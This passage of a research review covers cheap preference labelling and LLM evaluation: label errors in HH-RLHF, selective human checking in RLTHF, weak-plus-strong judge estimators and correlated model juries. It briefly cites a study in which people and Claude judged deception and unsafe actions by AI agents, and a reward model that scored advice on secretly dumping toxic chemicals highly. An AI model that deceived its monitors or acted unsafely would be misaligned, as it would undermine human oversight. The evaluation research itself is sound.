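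Other studies of HH-RLHF give less support to flipping a quarter of it. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked the labels with eight outside reward models. All eight scored the human-preferred reply below the other in only 7% of pairs, and five to seven did so in another 19%. Three people then reread a sample of 160 pairs. Of the cases where these readers and all eight models contradicted the original label, 64% were plain mistakes, compared with only 2% of the cases where the readers disagreed among themselves. Most of the rest involved matters of taste, different criteria or different thresholds for a good answer. In many harmlessness pairs both replies were bad, so flipping the label would still mark a bad reply as preferred.

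*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested a cleaning method similar to Microsoft's. The method trains reward models on a dataset and treats the labels that least match the models' predictions as mistakes. The scores below are the average ratings that a separate reward model gave to language models trained on HH-RLHF.

| Who identified the doubtful labels | Flip them | Remove them |
|---|---|---|
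| Reward models trained on HH-RLHF | 5.248 | 6.333 |
| Majority of six outside reward models | 7.010 | 7.287 |

Without cleaning, the score was 6.001. Flipping labels helped when outside models chose them and hurt when models trained on the same data chose them. Removing doubtful pairs worked better than flipping in both cases, and generally across the study's four datasets.

### What live annotators would change

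In Microsoft's experiments, the stand-in for the human annotator always gave the answer the test counted as correct. Real annotators would sometimes answer differently, especially on pairs chosen for their difficulty. Even Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with the crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF. RLTHF also counts each human label four times, which increases the effect of any mistake.

A developer could collect several labels for each hard pair, but that would use up part of the saving. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs, so 6% is about 9,700. At about $26 per expert comparison, labelling every pair once would cost $4.2 million, and labelling only the 6% would cost about $250,000. Having three experts label each hard pair would raise that to about $760,000.

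Results from simulated annotators may not carry over to real ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active selection, in which a program picks the most informative pairs to label, on simulated control tasks. Its main experiments used error-free labels computed from the true reward, and its own selection method often did well. With labels from real crowdworkers, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random pairs, although none learned the crowd's preferences well.

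Selection rules also differ in which pairs count as informative. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes asking people about near-ties, where the two answers have similar rewards. People are also likely to disagree on these pairs, so each label may carry more random error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of statistical methods, treats the choice of annotator as part of the same problem, whereas RLTHF chooses only the pairs.

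### Confident mistakes

RLTHF can miss errors that GPT-4o and the reward model share. Suppose GPT-4o consistently picks longer answers. The reward model learns this pattern and scores long answers highly, so GPT-4o's wrong labels end up near the top of the ranking, where nobody checks them. The pairs in which GPT-4o correctly chose a short answer look anomalous. Some go to people, who can confirm the label, but the program may flip the correct labels of the most extreme pairs.

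The human labels can gradually correct such a bias if enough of the affected pairs reach people. In RLTHF, people also start by checking less than 0.1% of the data, taken from the top of the ranking, which is at most about 160 pairs in HH-RLHF. This check would reveal that GPT-4o had misunderstood the task, but could easily miss a bias that affects a few percent of pairs.

The method in *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of disagreement, sending people the answers on which the reward model's score conflicts most with how likely the language model was to write them. In one example, the reward model gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals, because its training had not covered environmental harm. The method flagged the answer because the language model was unlikely to write it. If the language model had been likely to write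 it, the two models would have counted as agreeing, which the researchers consider low-risk.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) show how many errors an AI system can make even when it is confident. They had the system and live raters check 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. The system judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. The researchers used the raters' majority verdicts only for the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence.

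| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People, majority verdict | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI system, with people judging the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

Sending only 15% of the sentences to people raised overall accuracy, even though people were less accurate than the system on the full set. But only about 111 of the system's roughly 236 errors were in the low-confidence group, so people had no chance to correct the other 53%.

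Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found no such gain on a broader set of tasks, such as spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but they often erred on different questions. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given 78.0%. They tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and human input, and even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

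Sonnet's stated confidence was too poor a guide to whether it was right, since it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without its suggestions, but only 20.6% of the time when they saw three of its candidate answers. Developers using RLTHF should therefore probably hide GPT-4o's choice from annotators.

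Neither study tested preference data or retrained a reward model between rounds, so they don't show that RLTHF would fail with live annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It starts from pairs that people have labelled and finds those its reward model gets wrong. For each one, it retrieves up to eight similar unlabelled pairs, which language models label using human-labelled examples as a guide. This method can catch mistakes the reward model makes with high confidence, because it checks the model's predictions against human labels.

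In a one-round test, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by 2.3 points when people checked the new pairs and by 0.1 when models checked them without human examples. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, while those with written guidance, search engines and AI tools added 3.2. The researchers did not compare human labels on targeted pairs with human labels on randomly chosen pairs.

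RLTHF could use some of its human labels to check random pairs from the top of the ranking for confident mistakes. If 5% of the trusted labels on those pairs were wrong, 400 expert checks would find about 20 errors and cost roughly $10,500. A random sample could also be used to estimate the share of trusted labels that are wrong, which the hard cases cannot, though estimating it cheaply calls for different sampling rates.

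## Splitting a budget between a cheap and an expensive judge

RLTHF needed correct labels on individual pairs because it trained on them. A developer who only wants to know how often one model beats another needs an accurate win rate, so mistakes on single pairs matter less. Suppose a weak judge, such as a small model, can compare thousands of pairs cheaply, but the budget covers only a few hundred verdicts from a strong judge, such as an expert. The win rate estimated from the weak judge's verdicts will have little random error but may be biased, while the estimate from the expert's verdicts will have much more random error but no bias relative to the expert's own standard.

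Statisticians call methods that combine a cheap and an expensive judge *prediction-powered inference*. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how to divide a fixed budget between the two.

### Correcting the weak judge's average

The weak judge scores every item, for example 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A program then consults the strong judge on some items, chosen at random with a known probability, and gives each item a corrected score:

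- strong judge not consulted: weak score
- strong judge consulted: weak score + (strong score − weak score) / probability of consulting

The estimated win rate is the average of these scores. Suppose the program consults the strong judge on 10% of items, and the weak judge has marked a loss as a win. The item keeps its wrong score of 1 nine times out of ten. The other time, the strong judge corrects it, and the score becomes 1 + (0 − 1)/0.1 = −9. The expected score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, the same score the strong judge would give.

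The same calculation works for every item and every probability above zero, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the weak judge is. The division makes each correction also account for similar mistakes that nobody checked. But a few large corrections add random error, especially if the strong judge checks few items.

"Unbiased" here means relative to the strong judge. If the expert favours long answers, so will the estimate.

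### How many strong labels to buy

Two quantities determine the best split. One is the variance of the strong judge's scores, which is 0.25 for a win rate of 50%. The other is the weak judge's squared error, the average squared difference between the two judges' scores. If both judges give only wins and losses, this is the share of items on which they disagree. The estimate's expected squared error and its cost are then:

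error = (variance − squared error + squared error / share) / number of items

cost = number of items × (share × strong price + weak price)

Consulting the strong judge on a smaller share of items leaves money for more items but makes the corrections noisier. The best compromise is:

share = √( (weak price / strong price) × squared error / (variance − squared error) )

The table applies the formula to a weak judge that costs 1% as much as the strong one. Reaching the target standard error of 2.5 percentage points with the strong judge alone would take 400 labels.

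| Agreement between the judges | Best share | Items scored | Strong labels | Total cost, in strong labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 1,920 | 96 | 115 | 71% |
| 90% | 8% | 2,200 | 180 | 202 | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 1,680 | 336 | 353 | 12% |
| 75% or less | 100% | 400 | 400 | 400 | none |

The saving falls quickly as agreement drops. Below about 75%, the best policy is to drop the weak judge.

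Price matters less than accuracy. Even a free weak judge would save only 60% at 90% agreement and 20% at 80%. At Lee and colleagues' prices of $0.06 for a model label and $0.67 for an ordinary human label, a weak judge with 90% agreement saves about 25%. If the human label comes from an expert and costs $26, the same judge saves 55%, and the best share of items to send to the expert falls to about 4%.

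### Giving the weak judge less weight

*Power tuning* refines the basic estimator by multiplying the weak judge's scores by a weight wherever they appear in the formula. A weight of 1 gives the basic estimator, and a weight of 0 removes the weak judge's scores entirely. The estimate stays unbiased at any fixed weight because the correction removes, on average, whatever the weak scores add.

A weight below 1 helps because the two judges sometimes disagree. Suppose a win scores +½ and a loss scores −½. If a weak judge with 90% agreement reports a win, the strong judge will confirm it nine times out of ten, so the best guess at the strong score is 0.9 × ½ − 0.1 × ½ = 0.4. This is 0.8 times the weak score, so the best weight is 0.8. With 80% agreement, the best guess is 0.3 and the best weight is 0.6.

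The next table shows the recalculated savings at the same prices, with the share of strong labels adjusted to suit the new weight. The calculation assumes a win rate of 50% and a weak judge that is equally reliable on wins and losses.

| Agreement | Best weight | Saving without tuning | Saving with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | 71% | 72% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 50% | 54% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 12% | 26% |
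| 70% | 0.4 | none | 9% |

Tuning the weight helps mediocre judges most. It more than doubles the saving from a judge with 80% agreement and makes one with 70% agreement slightly useful. In practice, the developer has to estimate the weight from the items that both judges have scored. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this after collecting all the labels.

### Consulting the strong judge more on hard items

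If the weak judge makes most of its mistakes on recognisable kinds of item, a developer can do better than giving the strong judge a random sample by consulting it more often on those kinds. The optimal probability of consulting the strong judge on an item is proportional to the square root of the weak judge's expected squared error on that item. If the formula gives a probability above a certain threshold, the program always consults the strong judge.

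Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and the weak judge agrees with the strong one on 98% of the easy items and 82% of the hard ones. Mistakes are nine times as common on hard items, so the program consults the strong judge three times as often on them, for 11% of hard items compared with 3.7% of easy ones. At the earlier prices, and without power tuning, the cost falls from 50% of the baseline to 41%.

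RLTHF sent people only the items that looked doubtful, so it risked missing confident mistakes. Here every item has some chance of being checked, and checks on easy items get more weight because they are rarer. Confident mistakes are therefore still weighted correctly in the average.

But the program must correctly identify which items are hard. If it mixed up the two groups, using the strong judge on 11% of easy items and 3.7% of hard ones, the cost would rise to 90% of the baseline. The estimate would still be unbiased, but a random sample would be much cheaper.

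Developers often estimate the weak judge's expected error from its own confidence. If the judge assigns a probability of g to a win and its probabilities are accurate, its expected squared error is g × (1 − g), which is 0.25 at 50% confidence and about 0.01 at 99%. But if it is right only 80% of the time when its confidence is 99%, the true squared error on those items is about 0.20. The program then consults the strong judge less than a quarter as often as it should, and the few corrections it makes are very large.

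Overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence for this reason. Raising every item's probability of going to the strong judge protects against overconfidence, but if every probability reaches 1, the strong judge labels everything and the split saves no money.

### Results on Chatbot Arena data

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1, using real prompts and 1,073 pairs of real answers from Chatbot Arena. Both judges were language models. The strong judge was the majority verdict of ten calls to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, five with the answers in each order. The weak judge was Gemma-3 4B, a small model that the researchers had trained on other pairs to predict Gemini's verdicts.

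The method that favoured hard items needed about 40% of the budget that Gemini alone would have needed to reach a typical error of 5 percentage points. It needed about 50% when the data included only the quarter of items where Gemma was most certain and the quarter where it was least certain.

On the full data, choosing hard items did little better than the best random sample, because Gemma's estimated uncertainty didn't vary much. An "oracle" version that knew Gemma's actual error on each item did much better on several datasets, so better estimates of the weak judges' uncertainty could have helped. The best fixed share improved results substantially in all the experiments, so it is the safer choice for a developer without good uncertainty estimates.

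The 40% figure shows how cheaply Gemma can substitute for Gemini. Human votes might be harder to predict, particularly for a small model trained on another model's verdicts. If Gemini had a bias that people don't share, the method would have reproduced it. The researchers also tested the method with human labels of whether a system's answers were correct and supported by the document it cited. It saved money there too, but choosing hard items again added little.

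The researchers took the settings for the Chatbot Arena test from comparisons between other models. A developer without such data has to use strong labels to estimate them. When the researchers estimated the settings from the first 200 items, accuracy improved less. At a win rate of 50%, those 200 labels alone give a standard error of about 3.5 points, and 100 labels are enough for an error of 5 points. If a developer needs only a rough estimate, estimating the settings can therefore use more strong labels than the method saves.

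### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a weak judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, its labels can help at most as much as doubling the number of strong labels. A developer with 500 strong labels and any number of weak ones could then never do better than someone with 1,000 strong labels.

The limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Two new models get all of those right and some others too, for accuracies of 85% and 90%. The judge marks every extra correct answer as wrong, so it scores the first model at 95% and the second at 90%, ranking the better model lower. Strong labels can correct the ranking, but the theorem limits how much the judge can help.

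The theorem has several conditions:

- Each score is a simple yes or no, such as correct or incorrect.
- The strong labels come from a random sample of the items.
- The estimator is unbiased and uses only the two judges' scores, not the content of the prompts.
- The weak judge agrees with the strong one at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

The win-rate example above doesn't meet the last condition, because the model wins 50% of the time and the judge agrees with people 90% of the time, so a saving of more than half is possible. Safety tests often do meet it. People judged 97.55% of the answers from Beaver-v3, the final Safe RLHF model, to be harmless, so a model judge would have to agree with people on more than 97.55% of answers before a saving of more than half was possible. The annotators for the related BeaverTails data agreed with each other on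 81.68%.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that no unbiased estimator can beat the tuned one. Three numbers describe everything about two yes-or-no scores: how often the model succeeds, how often the weak judge recognises a success, and how often it recognises a failure. From these, a standard result called the Cramér–Rao bound gives the lowest variance that any unbiased estimator can have. The tuned estimator reaches it exactly. With unlimited weak labels, it multiplies the value of the strong labels by:

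1 / (1 − correlation²)

where the correlation is between the two judges' scores.

The second part derives the largest correlation the conditions allow. Take a model that succeeds on 90% of items and a judge that agrees with the strong judge on 90%. In the best case, the judge catches all the failures, which are 10% of items, and its disagreements are all good answers that it rejects, which are another 10%. Half of its rejections are then mistaken. The squared correlation is 0.44, and the strong labels are worth 1.8 times as many. If both figures rise to 99%, the factor becomes 1.98, and it approaches 2 without reaching it as they rise further.

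A judge that makes the same mistakes as an older model does much worse. If the new model is right whenever the judge is right, as in the ranking example, the factor is at most 1.125.

Dorner and colleagues also extended the result to better judges. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises from 2 to 4, and if it makes a tenth as many, the limit rises to 20. The limit on the tuned estimator still holds when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, as long as the judge is no more accurate than the model after its probabilities are recalibrated.

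In practice the factor was often well below 2. Across all of MMLU, a general knowledge test, the factor for yes-or-no verdicts exceeded 2 only when leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead, the factor also slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B, a somewhat weaker model. On MT-Bench, the factor for GPT-4's verdicts approached 2 for some models but never reached it. This matches the formula, which gives a factor of 1.96 at a 50% win rate for a judge with 85% agreement that is equally reliable on wins and losses.

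The theorem doesn't cover consulting the strong judge more often on hard items, but doing so may not help much at the frontier. Dorner and colleagues split MMLU into its 57 subjects and found that using GPT-4 to judge stronger models reduced the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than a factor of 2 in every subject. A better way around the limit is to find tasks where checking is much easier than answering, or to train a specialised judge where labels are plentiful.

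### Using what is known about the judge's errors

An estimator can also get below the variance limit by accepting a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this by restricting the judge's assumed error rate to a plausible range.

Suppose a judge flags 15% of a model's answers as unsafe. If it catches 80% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the true unsafe rate is:

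(0.15 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 7.1%

If the judge wrongly flags only 8% of safe answers, the same calculation gives 9.7%. The result is very sensitive to the judge's error rates, and 100 human labels would include only about seven unsafe answers from which to estimate the share of unsafe answers the judge catches.

The researchers used the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates. Their program then searched for the unsafe rate, and the error rates within those ranges, that best fit all the labels, human and automatic. The ranges rule out implausible error rates when human labels are scarce, and they narrow as more human labels arrive.

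On data from PKU-SafeRLHF, this lowered the mean squared error by about 9% compared with prediction-powered estimates, a gain equivalent to having roughly 10% more human labels. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence, with separate error rates for each group, lowered the mean squared error by more than 30% when labels were scarce.

If the assumed error rates are wrong, they bias the estimate, and with enough human labels this bias outweighs the reduction in variance. Suppose fixing the error rates lowers the variance by 0.05 divided by the number of human labels, but shifts the estimate by one percentage point. The assumptions help up to 500 labels, beyond which the squared bias of 0.0001 exceeds the reduction in variance. When failures are rare, the false-alarm rate needs the most care. At an unsafe rate of 7%, an error in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate about 13 times as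 much as an equal error in the catch rate.

Shen and colleagues proved their results for fixed error rates. The practical version instead uses ranges estimated from the same labels, so the evidence for it is experimental.

### Several judges and whole leaderboards

Developers often have more than two judges to choose from. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to any number of judges. In a cascade, for example, a small model scores everything, a larger model corrects it on a sample, and a person corrects the larger model on a smaller sample. The extended method determines which judges should score the same items, how many items each should score, and how much weight to give the results.

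With small budgets, the method relied mainly on the cheaper model judges, and it added more expensive ones as the budget grew. To choose well, it needs an estimate of how the judges' scores vary together, which a developer must get from earlier data or from a first batch of items that all the judges score.

Leaderboards don't choose pairs of models at random, and may favour close contests, new models or popular ones. If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe people's preferences exactly, the pairs with the most votes have too much influence on the ranking, and collecting more votes doesn't fix this. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) divide each human vote's contribution by the probability that the site would choose that pair. They then add a model judge's predictions on other prompts and use the human votes to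 correct those predictions.

Such rankings need the extra precision. In October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th. The plausible range for the top five models averaged 27 ranks.

The method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in simulations, partly by letting the site choose cheaper comparisons more often as the judge improves. But Sargent and colleagues also proved that unless the judge is perfect, the site has to keep sampling every pair at random some of the time. Otherwise the site can't reliably measure the judge's errors on the pairs it neglects.

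### Juries that make the same mistakes

A developer without a strong judge might hope to build one from several weaker models. The earlier calculation for a majority of independent judges makes this look promising, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven developers were worth only about two independent judges. The calculation uses a formula from survey sampling:

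effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

On the first task in the table, the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges gave 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 effective votes. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would give only 2.6 effective votes.

The first three tasks test whether one statement follows from another or which of two explanations fits a story. The last uses preference pairs from RewardBench.

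| Task | Effective votes | Accuracy of the jury | Accuracy of the best judge | Predicted accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The jury did worse than its best member on three tasks and barely better on the fourth. Unanimity was also a weak guarantee of correctness. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent.

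On the first three tasks, the judges' shared errors may come partly from how an error is defined. The right answer is whatever most of 100 people chose, so judges who side with a large minority are all counted as wrong. But RewardBench has a definite answer for each pair, and its jury had the fewest effective votes.

Choosing models from different developers helped little. The three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Excluding one unstable method, more sophisticated voting rules closed at most 11% of the gap between the jury's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

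Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports error correlations on LLMBar of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. At a correlation of 0.7, ten votes are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The ten Gemini calls in the Chatbot Arena test may therefore have added little beyond balancing the order of the answers.

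A jury can still serve as the weak judge in a prediction-powered estimate. The jurors don't need to be independent, because the correction measures the errors of the jury as a whole against the strong labels. But an extra juror is worth paying for only if it brings the jury's scores closer to the strong judge's.

### When the judge changes

Developers also replace judges as better models appear, which can change a model's score even if its answers stay the same. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on four sets of judgments. Of the 18 upgrades they tested from one judge to the next, only two reliably improved accuracy, and both were from the smallest Qwen3 model to the second smallest. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before.

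The effect of upgrading the judge also depended on the dataset. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 68%, but lowered it from 78% to 77% on PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons. No judge was best on every dataset. The stronger judges were less biased, but the newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answer order was reversed.

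Replacing the weak judge in a prediction-powered estimate can make it more or less precise, but the estimate still targets the strong judge's average. The developer has to recalculate the best share and weight, because they depend on how often the two judges agree. Replacing the strong judge changes the quantity being measured, so win rates from before and after the change are not comparable.

The remedy is to have the old and new strong judges score some of the same items. The method of Cowen-Breen and colleagues can estimate the difference between the two judges' average scores directly, using cheaper judges to reduce the number of items both strong judges must score.

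Changing the judging procedure can matter as much as changing the model. In another of Yang and colleagues' experiments, two judges debated before giving a verdict, which raised measured accuracy by up to 32 points when a weak judge debated a much stronger one. But the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't parse a judge's first verdict, and it didn't record how often this happened. Some of the apparent benefit of debate may therefore have come from replacing unreadable verdicts with readable ones.
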